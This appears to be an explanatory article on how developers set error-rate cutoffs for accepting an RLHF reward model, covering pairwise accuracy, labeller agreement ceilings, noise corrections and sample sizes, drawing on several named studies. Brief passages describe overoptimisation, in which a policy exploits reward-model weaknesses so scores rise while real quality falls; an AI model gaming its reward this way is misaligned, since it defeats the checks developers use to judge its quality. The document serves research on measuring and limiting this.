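# Error-rate thresholds for accepting a learned reward model: how the cutoff is chosen and what it guarantees about the trained policy

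## What is a reward model's error rate, and what does a threshold on it decide?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would find the answer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the policy learns from the reward model's scores and not directly from people, developers usually first check the reward model against human judgements it wasn't trained on. The error rate is the share of these judgements it disagrees with, and the acceptance threshold, or cutoff, is the highest error rate at which developers will go ahead with training the policy.

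*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the recipe famous. It describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human preferences as the reward signal. Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had applied the recipe to a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts, and documented each step in unusual detail.

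### From comparisons to scores

The data are comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries. The summaries came from the policy at that time, the initial policy (the model before any reinforcement learning), the Reddit users who wrote the posts, and various baselines. Most pairs were judged by only one labeller.

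To turn verdicts into scores, developers borrow a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each answer a score r and makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

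The network itself is normally a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's last internal state into a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human verdicts as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point, 0.69 when the two answers tie, and 1.31 when the preferred answer trails by one point. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

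### The held-out test

Developers keep some of the comparisons out of training and use them as a test. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and the error rate is one minus that share. The formula in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward-model quality, counts only pairs where the preferred answer scores strictly higher, so a tie goes down as an error. (The same study remarks that few earlier papers on alignment had reported how well their reward models performed.)

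Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out pairs and the reward model's ranking matches the human choice on 720 of them. The model's pairwise accuracy is 72% and its error rate is 28%, so it would pass a 30% error cutoff but fail a 25% one. Coin flips would match on about 500 pairs, so the useful range of accuracy starts at 50%. It ends some way below 100% because labellers disagree with one another.

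The error rate does not reflect the size of the gap between the two scores. A pair that the reward model gets right by 0.1 points counts the same as a pair that it gets right by 5 points, although their losses are 0.64 and 0.007. Further training can therefore lower the loss for some time without changing the error rate.

An error rate also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Stiennon and colleagues ran their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on several sets:

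| Held-out pairs | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, after training on Reddit posts only | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| A summary against a labeller's small improvement of it | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| The same kind of improvement, where it shortened the summary | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| A human-written summary against a copy with the participants' roles reversed | 97.2% | 2.8% |

The same network's error rate can therefore range from 3% to 37% depending on the test pairs, so a cutoff of "at most 30% error" is nearly meaningless unless those pairs are specified. The test format also matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for reward models, sets one correct answer against three wrong ones for most of its prompts, so chance accuracy on those prompts is 25%. An accuracy of 72% there is a considerably stronger result than 72% on pairs, where chance is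 50%.

### Optimising the policy

The simplest way for a developer to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers from the policy, scoring them all and keeping the top one. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert classes this as a sampling technique because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A larger n selects more strongly for high reward-model scores but takes more compute per answer.

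Policy-gradient training does change the weights. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers. Stiennon and colleagues ran it for a million answers, with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). They did not feed in the raw score, however. They subtracted a penalty:

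R = r(answer) − β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under the initial policy, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. With their β of 0.05, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.12 points. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, therefore write the objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence.

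Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters for an error-rate threshold because held-out pairs normally date from before policy training, so the test measures accuracy on the sort of answers that earlier models gave. For an on-policy measurement, the developer samples new pairs from the policy partway through training, pays people to label them and computes the same fraction again. The two figures can differ, and with enough optimisation the reward model's scores may keep rising after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall (overoptimisation).

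### Judging the finished policy

The last step is to check whether the policy improved. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare its summaries with human-written ones. The labellers preferred the summaries from the smaller policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time.

What such an evaluation tries to capture is the true reward, the quality that the developer actually wants and that the reward model approximates. The shortfall has a name, regret:

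regret = (average true reward of a policy optimised for the true reward) − (average true reward of a policy optimised for the learned reward model)

If an ideal training run on the true reward would produce summaries worth 8 points, and training on the learned reward model produces summaries worth 6.5 on the same scale, the regret is 1.5 points. Nobody can compute regret for human preferences, because doing so requires a policy trained on the true reward, and developers who could optimise the true reward would not need a reward model. Experimenters instead use a second, usually larger, reward model as the "gold" standard and treat its scores as the true reward.

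Regret is the loss of quality in the finished policy, while the error rate is the share of pairs the reward model misranks, measured before that policy exists. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared human with AI-generated preference labels, reports pairwise accuracy for its reward models but holds that their usefulness shows only when someone runs the reinforcement learning and has people evaluate the result. Setting a threshold on the error rate assumes that this rate, which is easier to measure than regret, predicts regret well enough.

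### Scalar models, written judgements and verifiers

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. A generative reward model is a language model that a developer prompts to act as a judge, writing out an assessment that ends with a verdict or a rating. It needs no preference training, which makes it easy to set up, though Lambert says such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model tests. The gap is not always large. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, the best scalar model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%, and Google's much more general Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a judge, scored 79.5%. Both types can rank pairs, so pairwise accuracy applies to both.

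A verifier grades one answer at a time as correct or incorrect, and that grade is the reward. It may be a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, or it may be another model. Its error rate is the share of answers it grades wrongly. This rate should not be compared directly with a pairwise error rate, for which random guessing gives 50%, because a verifier can have a much lower error rate and still be useless for training. If 90% of a policy's answers to hard problems are wrong, a verifier that fails every answer has an error rate of only 10%, but the policy can learn nothing from it. It also matters a good deal whether the verifier's errors are wrong answers passed or right answers failed, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish the two.

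### Three decisions

Developers can hang three separate decisions on the same accuracy figure, and each draws on a different feature of it.

When to stop training a reward model depends on whether its held-out accuracy is still rising. Once that accuracy levels off or drops, the model has begun to fit accidents of its training pairs. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to make a single pass through the data (one epoch) to avoid this, though Malik and colleagues found that a second pass can help. NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo-Aligner training software tells users to expect rising validation accuracy and gives an example in which the model reaches 69.57% and then goes on to the reinforcement-learning stage. The stopping decision doesn't require any particular accuracy, so a developer could stop at the peak whether it is 65% or 85%.

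When to stop collecting labels depends on how much accuracy more labels would add and what they would cost. In the summarisation work, each doubling of the training data added about 1.1 percentage points of held-out accuracy. At that rate, getting from 72% to 75% would take 2.7 doublings, or between six and seven times as many labels, and the existing set had already taken thousands of hours to label. Doubling the size of the network added about 1.8 points, so a bigger model may well be a cheaper way to reach 75%. A fixed accuracy target doesn't account for these differences, so it can commit a team to buying labels long after they have stopped being good value.

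The decision that needs an absolute level is whether to use the reward model in policy training, and the term "acceptance threshold" fits this decision best. It matters partly because training is expensive. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took roughly 320 GPU-days. In practice, though, developers often rank candidates and take the best, which selects one even when all of them are poor. Only a threshold lets developers reject every candidate. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model from different random seeds and took the one with the best validation performance. The *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes choosing the best candidate, using an in-house standard of best-of-n accuracy on mathematics problems with checked solutions. The developers had come to distrust pairwise accuracy on the original RewardBench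 after models that did well there did badly in their own tests.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, set an acceptance threshold for Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On 100 human-labelled items, 0.93 was the lowest confidence level above which at least 95% of Jev's verdicts were right. The 5% error limit covers only these confident verdicts; less confident ones can go to a stronger judge. In a further offline check, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe and raised no confident false alarms, so all its confident errors were of the kind a policy could exploit. Lee and colleagues therefore made acceptance depend on training runs as well. A run passes if the rate of harmful responses confidently passed as safe falls by a statistically significant amount. A significant rise calls for a different judge or a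 different form of reward, and an unclear result goes to human annotators. They had fixed only the 95% rule in advance, and they offer the other criteria as recommendations from a case study.

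## Why is accuracy on held-out human labels used to judge that a reward model is ready?

Held-out accuracy is used mainly because it takes minutes to measure, while training a policy on the reward model and asking people to judge the answers can take hundreds of GPU-days. Accuracy also fits the way a reward model learns, and it exposes some kinds of overfitting, though both of these arguments have gaps.

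### How a readiness check became necessary

Developers need a readiness check only if they finish the reward model before policy training starts. In an influential early version of the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) kept updating the reward model during policy training, so there was no single point at which anyone had to accept it. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describes training simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. While the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, people compared new clips of its behaviour, and the training software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. A poor reward model at the start did limited harm, because the policy's next clips would show people what had gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues report that this steady supply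 of labels kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues moved to collecting labels in batches. They sent labellers a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, and then optimised a policy against it. They wanted better labels, because labellers in an earlier project with continuous labelling had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. But a reward model that stays fixed during policy training can't learn from the errors that training exposes, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it is good enough.

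The reward model went through four generations, trained on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. Some of the comparisons for later generations included outputs from policies optimised against earlier ones, so errors still came to light, but only in batches.

To pick the best copy within a generation, they counted only held-out labels that the labeller had given with enough confidence. They set the confidence threshold separately for each labeller, at the level where they expected 80% agreement between the labeller's choices and their own. The 80% was therefore a standard for the test labels, not for the reward model. They also left the 1,913 posts used for model selection out of their published evaluations. This is good practice, because the best of ten candidates owes some of its score to luck on the particular pairs used to select it, and a fresh set removes that luck.

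The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 70.8% of pairs written by the smaller supervised model and on 69.7% of pairs written by the larger one. Agreement fell to 62.3% on pairs from the policy trained against it, though people also agreed with one another less often on those pairs.

### The cost of judging by results

Testing a reward model on held-out labels takes far less compute than training a policy against it. A test on 1,000 held-out pairs only requires the reward model to score 2,000 finished summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' policy run generated a million summaries token by token, scored them all and updated two networks on the results, which took about 320 GPU-days. Trying out ten copies of one reward model this way would have taken 3,200 GPU-days, and they also had at least seven learning rates to try. Policy training also needs more memory. Wang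 and colleagues point out that PPO keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward to come.

Judging a reward model by the policy it trains also means paying people for new labels, because each new policy produces answers that no earlier label covers. A developer pays for held-out labels once and can use them to test any number of reward models.

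Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose among the same 16 answers per prompt, but ran PPO with only 17 because it takes much more computation. In their view, the purpose of a reward-model benchmark is to predict later performance well enough that developers can skip the full experiment.

Measuring accuracy takes little compute, so developers can also use it to settle small questions that would never justify a policy run. Stiennon and colleagues tried discarding labels that the labeller had been unsure about, but this generally lowered the reward model's accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and one more on all of them together. Across seven public benchmarks, most of them plain accuracy tests, the best single dataset gave an average of 69.4% and the combination gave 68.9%,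 so combining the datasets did not improve on the best one. Making the same comparison with trained policies would have taken forty policy runs.

### What the training objective has to do with ranking

The usual loss rewards the network for predicting which answer people will prefer. Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B. The average loss on that pair is lowest when A leads by

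score gap = log [p / (1 − p)]

This gap is positive whenever p is above one half. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore rank every pair as the majority does, and no other ranking could achieve higher expected accuracy. In this sense, accuracy tests for the ranking that training is meant to produce.

The loss also puts a ceiling on the error rate. A misranked or tied pair costs at least log 2, or 0.693, and no pair costs less than zero, so

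error rate ≤ average loss / 0.693

An average held-out loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 29%, but this kind of guarantee is nearly useless for human preferences. If 72% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.59. The same bound then allows an error rate of up to 86%, when the actual rate is 28%.

Accuracy on held-out human labels is a natural measure of how well the reward model has learned its own task. That doesn't make it a good measure of how the policy will turn out, because the policy's answers may differ from those in the test and training pushes it toward whichever answers score highest.

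### Comparing scorers on different scales

Average loss is awkward for comparing reward models because it depends on how spread out their scores are. Suppose a reward model gets 72% of pairs right, scoring the preferred answer one point higher when it is right and one point lower when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.59. If the developer multiplies every score by three, the loss rises to 0.89, but accuracy stays at 72% because the model still ranks every pair the same way.

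Accuracy ignores the scale of the scores, which is exactly right for best-of-n sampling because the choice of the top answer depends only on their order. Scale does affect reinforcement learning, but a developer can compensate by adjusting the KL penalty's constant β, since tripling the reward has the same effect on the objective as dividing β by three. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

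Accuracy even allows comparison with scorers that are not reward models at all. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often several of them agreed with labellers on pairs of summaries from their smaller supervised model:

| Scorer | Agreement with labellers |
|---|---|
| Length of the summary | 54.4% |
| ROUGE (word overlap with a human-written summary) | 57.7% |
| Amount copied from the post | 58.0% |
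| Probability under the larger supervised model | 61.9% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% |

No other obvious measure would apply to a word count, a log probability and a neural network's output. The accuracy ranking also mattered in practice. When the researchers used ROUGE to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, human-judged quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model. This supports the criterion, but ROUGE trailed the larger reward model by 13 points in accuracy, a much wider gap than developers typically face when choosing between two copies of the same reward model.

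### Overfitting and the single epoch

The preference labels hold very little information compared with the size of the network. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 labels, at one bit each, would fit in about 8 kilobytes, while their larger reward model had 6.7 billion parameters. A network that size can memorise the labels, including the mistaken ones, so high accuracy on the training pairs doesn't show that it can predict human preferences on new pairs. Testing it on held-out pairs exposes memorisation because the network has never seen their labels.

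This danger also explains the convention of training for only one epoch, or one pass through the data. Every pair is new to the network during the first pass. On later passes, the network has already been trained on each pair's label and can begin to memorize it instead of learning what people like. Stiennon and colleagues stopped after one epoch, as did Liu and colleagues in their development runs.

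Christiano and colleagues controlled overfitting with a different rule, based on the loss. They trained several reward predictors and, for each, held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, or about 37%. They then adjusted a penalty on large weights so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This range could not serve as a pass mark, because a predictor with a training loss of 0.60 and a held-out loss of 0.68 falls within it but is hardly better than a coin flip, which has a loss of 0.69.

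Accuracy can miss one kind of overfitting that the loss would catch. With more training, a reward model may widen the gaps between its scores without changing how it ranks any pair, as if all its scores had been tripled. Its accuracy then stays the same while its held-out loss rises. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, so a developer who plans to train a policy on them has reason to track both measures.

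Malik and colleagues tested the convention of training reward models for one epoch in 2025. They trained reward models with different starting models, preference datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs, then listed the best one for each of 18 combinations of starting model and dataset. Eight of those 18 had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also did well in policy training, so the extra training had not inherently made them unsuitable for that use. The count doesn't isolate the effect of the second epoch, because the learning rate and random seed also varied. But it suggests that the one-epoch default is worth checking, and held-out accuracy makes that easy. Malik and colleagues remark that developers who had already moved to several epochs did not publish the experiments behind the choice.

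### Skywork-Reward-V2

In the recent Skywork project, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used held-out accuracy to choose both their training data and their models. They released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested its checkpoints on pairs that people had verified, and kept the most accurate checkpoint. They then searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones similar to the verified pairs, taking more where the checkpoint did worse. For each misranked pair they retrieved up to eight similar ones. For each correctly ranked pair they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the checkpoint gave to the human choice, so they retrieved three pairs when p was 70%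 and one when it was 90%. Language models labelled the new pairs with the help of similar human-verified examples.

In the second stage, the researchers used the best checkpoint to help sort tens of millions more pairs. Pairs whose existing label matched the checkpoint's prediction did not need relabelling, and language models re-examined the rest. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a further filter.

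The human-verified set is a less independent test than it sounds, because the same pairs were used to select the checkpoint, guide the search for data and serve as examples for the labelling models. Accuracy on them therefore probably overstates how good the reward model is. Liu and colleagues also ran a sanity check after each round on a separate human-labelled set, but they used those scores only for reference, not to guide the process.

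They also measured agreement with people on an internal held-out set, because most public benchmarks take their labels from language models or automatic procedures. The table sets those figures beside the average scores on seven public benchmarks:

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Public benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 71.0% | 75.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 72.1% | 70.8 |
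| GPT-4o, as a judge | 74.3% | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 75.6% | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama) | 81.2% | 85.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter model leads on both measures. The smallest model comfortably beats the two general-purpose judges on the public benchmarks but loses to both on human labels. A developer who required a reward model to do at least as well as GPT-4o would accept the smallest model based on the public benchmarks and reject it based on human labels. In recent model reports, "accuracy" often means accuracy on public benchmarks, which is not quite the criterion Stiennon and colleagues used.

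Liu and colleagues then trained policies with two of their new reward models and two older Skywork ones. The policy scores below are averages over four chat benchmarks, in which a language model grades the answers:

| Reward model | Public benchmark average | Policy from Llama 3.1 8B | Policy from Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8 billion | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
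| Older Skywork, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama) | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, a more accurate reward model always gave a better result. This is strong evidence for the criterion, but it comes from four reward models from one developer, and Malik and colleagues found a weaker connection in their own PPO runs.

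The results support a fixed cutoff much less. With the older 8-billion-parameter reward model, the Llama policy finished 1.6 points below supervised fine-tuning alone, while the Qwen policy finished 5.9 points above it. A cutoff low enough to accept that reward model would therefore have been right for Qwen and wrong for Llama. The choice of test also matters. On the original RewardBench, the older 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 and the new 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.4, so a developer relying on that benchmark alone would have picked the older model, which trained worse policies.

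### Achieved accuracies and selection rules

Stiennon et al. and Liu et al. reported the accuracies their reward models reached and the rules they used to choose among candidates. Neither rule is an acceptance threshold, since neither can reject every candidate. Stiennon et al. noted that their 6.7-billion-parameter model was approaching the accuracy of a single person, but they did not make this a condition for using the model.

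Liu and colleagues come closest to giving a numerical target, in their advice on budgeting for preference data. They suggest that a developer choose a target score, then estimate how many curated pairs it will take to get there. In their worked example, the target is an average of about 73.5 on six benchmarks, which an 8-billion-parameter reward model can reach with roughly 290,000 curated pairs. At an assumed 50 cents each, 100,000 human-verified pairs would use up the whole $50,000 budget, so they suggest buying 50,000 and spending the rest on labels from language models. They also suggest that spending can end once another million curated pairs adds less than some chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

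The 73.5 was the score of the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. It is a sensible goal for a team that wants to lead a ranking, but it is an odd test of readiness because the target rises whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though the policy needs no more accuracy than before. The 0.3-point rule determines only when to stop buying labels.

Malik and colleagues say good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. This implies a minimum accuracy, but they don't give a number. They advise using the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one in one's own set-up, instead of downloading the top model and trusting its score.

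## How is a cutoff chosen when human labels are noisy and limited in number?

Labellers disagree with one another, so no reward model can match all their labels, and a 90% accuracy cutoff may be impossible to meet. To choose a cutoff, a developer first works out the highest accuracy that the labels allow, then checks that there are enough held-out pairs to tell whether a reward model is above or below the cutoff. The developer can then set the cutoff in several ways, and the same model can pass under one and fail under another.

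### The accuracy ceiling

If a share p of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model does best by siding with the majority. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen labeller is then

best accuracy on the pair = max(p, 1 − p)

The ceiling for a test set is the average of this figure over all its pairs. Two randomly chosen labellers agree when both choose A or both choose B:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

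If each labeller gives the majority's answer with probability p = 0.8 on every pair, two labellers agree only 68% of the time. A reward model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a labeller 80% of the time, which is the ceiling. A reward model can therefore agree with a labeller more often than another labeller does, without superhuman judgement.

In practice developers measure the agreement rate and have to infer the ceiling from it, and a single agreement rate is compatible with many ceilings. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time on the training comparisons. If every pair divided people to the same degree, p would be 0.83 and the ceiling 83%. But people would also agree 72% of the time if they were unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 56%. No reward model can beat a coin flip on an evenly split pair,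 so the ceiling would then be only 72%. For any agreement rate A, the limits are

A ≤ ceiling ≤ [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

A second measurement narrows this range. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers' own choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. Agreement would have stayed at 72% if all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, because three votes on such a pair are as random as one. It would have risen to 78% if every pair had divided people in the same proportion and the researchers were as reliable as the labellers. The ceiling for these summaries is therefore probably much closer to 83% than to 72%, although only part of the data had enough repeated labels for this check.

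### How often people agree

Agreement depends on who does the labelling and on how similar the two answers are. These are Stiennon and colleagues' figures for summaries, leaving out comparisons where someone was indifferent:

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labellers with one another, training comparisons | 72% |
| Labellers with researchers, summaries from the small supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
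| Researchers with one another, same summaries | 73% ± 4% |
| Labellers with one another, news summaries | 66.9% |
| Researchers with one another, after discussing the comparisons | about 95% |

The last row suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights rather than lasting differences in taste, though people who discuss a comparison may also just defer to each other.

Without discussion, the researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which set a supervised model's summary against a human-written one. They agreed on only about 65% of the hardest, which were between two samples from the same trained policy. By the formula above, the ceiling is at most 89% for the easiest comparisons and 77% for the hardest. A cutoff of 80% would be reasonable for the easy pairs but unreachable for the hard ones, so a developer who changes the mix of test pairs has to set the cutoff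 again.

Newer datasets don't show much better agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement among three experts on MT-Bench, where people compare two chatbots' conversations with a user. The experts had three options, so 66% is stronger agreement than it would be with two.

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that corrects for chance:

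alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0 means that people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language-model answers. If people had two options and chose each equally often, 0.28 would mean that they agreed on 64% of pairs and that a reward model's accuracy could be at most 76%. For preferences between generated videos, alpha was 0.04, which on the same assumption limits accuracy to at most 60%, so a 75% cutoff chosen for text would reject every possible reward model for video.

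### Correcting for random label errors

A ceiling limits how well any reward model can score on the labels. Developers may also want to know how often the reward model picks the answer that is really better. Suppose that each pair has a better answer and that labellers name the wrong one at random, with probability e. If the reward model's true accuracy is a, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

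observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for the true accuracy gives

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed accuracy of 72% then has very different meanings depending on e:

| Label error rate e | True accuracy implied by an observed 72% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 28% | 100% |

At e = 30% the formula gives 105%, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

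A developer can also run the correction backwards to set a cutoff. If the developer wants a true accuracy of 90% and believes that 20% of the labels are wrong, the cutoff should be an observed accuracy of 74%. If 25% are wrong, it should be 70%.

The labellers' error rate e can be estimated from how often they agree, because two labellers with independent errors agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72% implies that e is about 17%, so a single labeller is right 83% of the time. If errors are random, a reward model that agrees with labellers as often as they agree with one another is exactly as reliable as one labeller, so a model that matches labellers 72% of the time also has a true accuracy of 83%.

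This result is fragile because dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 pairs and e = 25%, the 95% interval around the corrected figure of 94% runs from about 88% to nearly 100%.

The formula also assumes that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, but both are more likely on close pairs. Suppose the labels and the reward model are always right on the easy half of the pairs, and each is independently right 60% of the time on the other half. The reward model's true accuracy is then 80%, and its observed accuracy is 76%. Since 20% of the labels are wrong, the formula gives 93%, which is 13 points too high.

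Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, provide some evidence that real labels behave like this. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, twelve times each. They sorted the pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 matched the original human labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it matched 83% of them. These figures don't measure e directly, because GPT-4 is no substitute for a second human labeller and the reward model had trained on the same labels, but they make a single error rate for all pairs look implausible.

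### Biases that labellers share

The correction fails completely when labellers make the same mistake for the same reason. Take 1,000 pairs, and suppose that on 100 of them every labeller picks the longer answer although it is worse. Two reward models each get 720 of the other 900 pairs right. One has learned to favour length and matches all 100 biased labels, and the other picks the better answer every time:

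| Reward model | Observed accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the length bias | 82% | 72% |
| Resists it | 72% | 82% |

The correction raises both observed figures but leaves them in the same wrong order. Measuring agreement doesn't help either, because the labellers agree perfectly on the pairs they get wrong.

More labels of the same kind won't expose a shared bias, so a developer needs labels from another source. *Elephant in the Room* describes one attempt, a cleaned version of the HH-RLHF test sets. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair four times, without regard to the original label. The researchers kept a pair if at least three of the four verdicts agreed, even if those verdicts contradicted the original label. They dropped pairs with a two-two split as too vague, along with pairs that had a toxic preferred answer, identical answers or an empty answer.

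Removing empty and identical answers is clearly right, but the other steps change what the test measures. The vague pairs have the lowest accuracy ceiling, so removing them makes any given accuracy easier to reach, and a cutoff chosen for the original sets would be too lenient for the cleaned ones. Because GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, accuracy on the cleaned sets measures agreement with GPT-4 more than agreement with people, which would favor a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences.

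Another approach is to use questions with checkable answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 answers to each of several hundred prompts in mathematics, programming and other subjects, and graded them automatically. They dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly to exclude lucky guesses. From each remaining set, they drew pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. These labels contain almost no human error, yet the best of the 16 scorers they tested averaged only 69% accuracy, so labelling mistakes don't always explain low accuracy. A developer would still need human labels to test tone, tact and anything else without a checkable answer.

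### How many pairs a cutoff needs

Even with perfect labels, measured accuracy varies with the pairs that happen to be in the test set. For n independent pairs, the 95% interval around an accuracy a is roughly

a ± 1.96 √[a(1 − a) / n]

At 75% accuracy and 1,000 pairs, this is plus or minus 2.7 points. A reward model that scores 75% could well have a true accuracy of 73% or 77%. ("True accuracy" here means the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar pairs and labels.)

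A developer therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be. One option is to accept any reward model that scores at least 75%, but then a model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% passes about half the time. A stricter option is to set the passing score high enough that such a model passes only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test). With 1,000 pairs, the passing score is then 77.3%. A reward model with a true accuracy of 77% reaches that score only a little over 40% of the time, so the developer will usually reject it even though it is good enough.

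The remedy is more pairs, and the number rises steeply as the reward model's true accuracy approaches the cutoff. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of passing the strict test with a 75% cutoff:

| True accuracy of the reward model | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 100 |
| 80% | about 440 |
| 77% | about 2,840 |
| 76% | about 11,500 |

With 500 held-out pairs, a team can reliably tell whether a reward model meets a 75% cutoff only if the model is well above or well below it. The sample is too small to justify a cutoff as precise as 75.5%.

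Labelling more pairs is usually better than collecting repeated votes on the same ones. Lin and colleagues calculated how many votes a developer needs to estimate p for a single pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An evenly split pair takes 97 votes, and even a pair on which 90% of people agree takes 35. Labelling a whole test set this thoroughly would be very expensive. But without any repeated votes, the developer can't measure agreement and so can't estimate the ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues compromised by collecting one label for most comparisons and drawing 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool.

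### Comparing two reward models on the same pairs

When the question is whether a new reward model beats an old one, a developer can get much more out of the same labels by testing both on the same pairs. The pairs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so the comparison depends only on the rest. If b is the number of pairs that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right, then

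z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level. This is McNemar's test.

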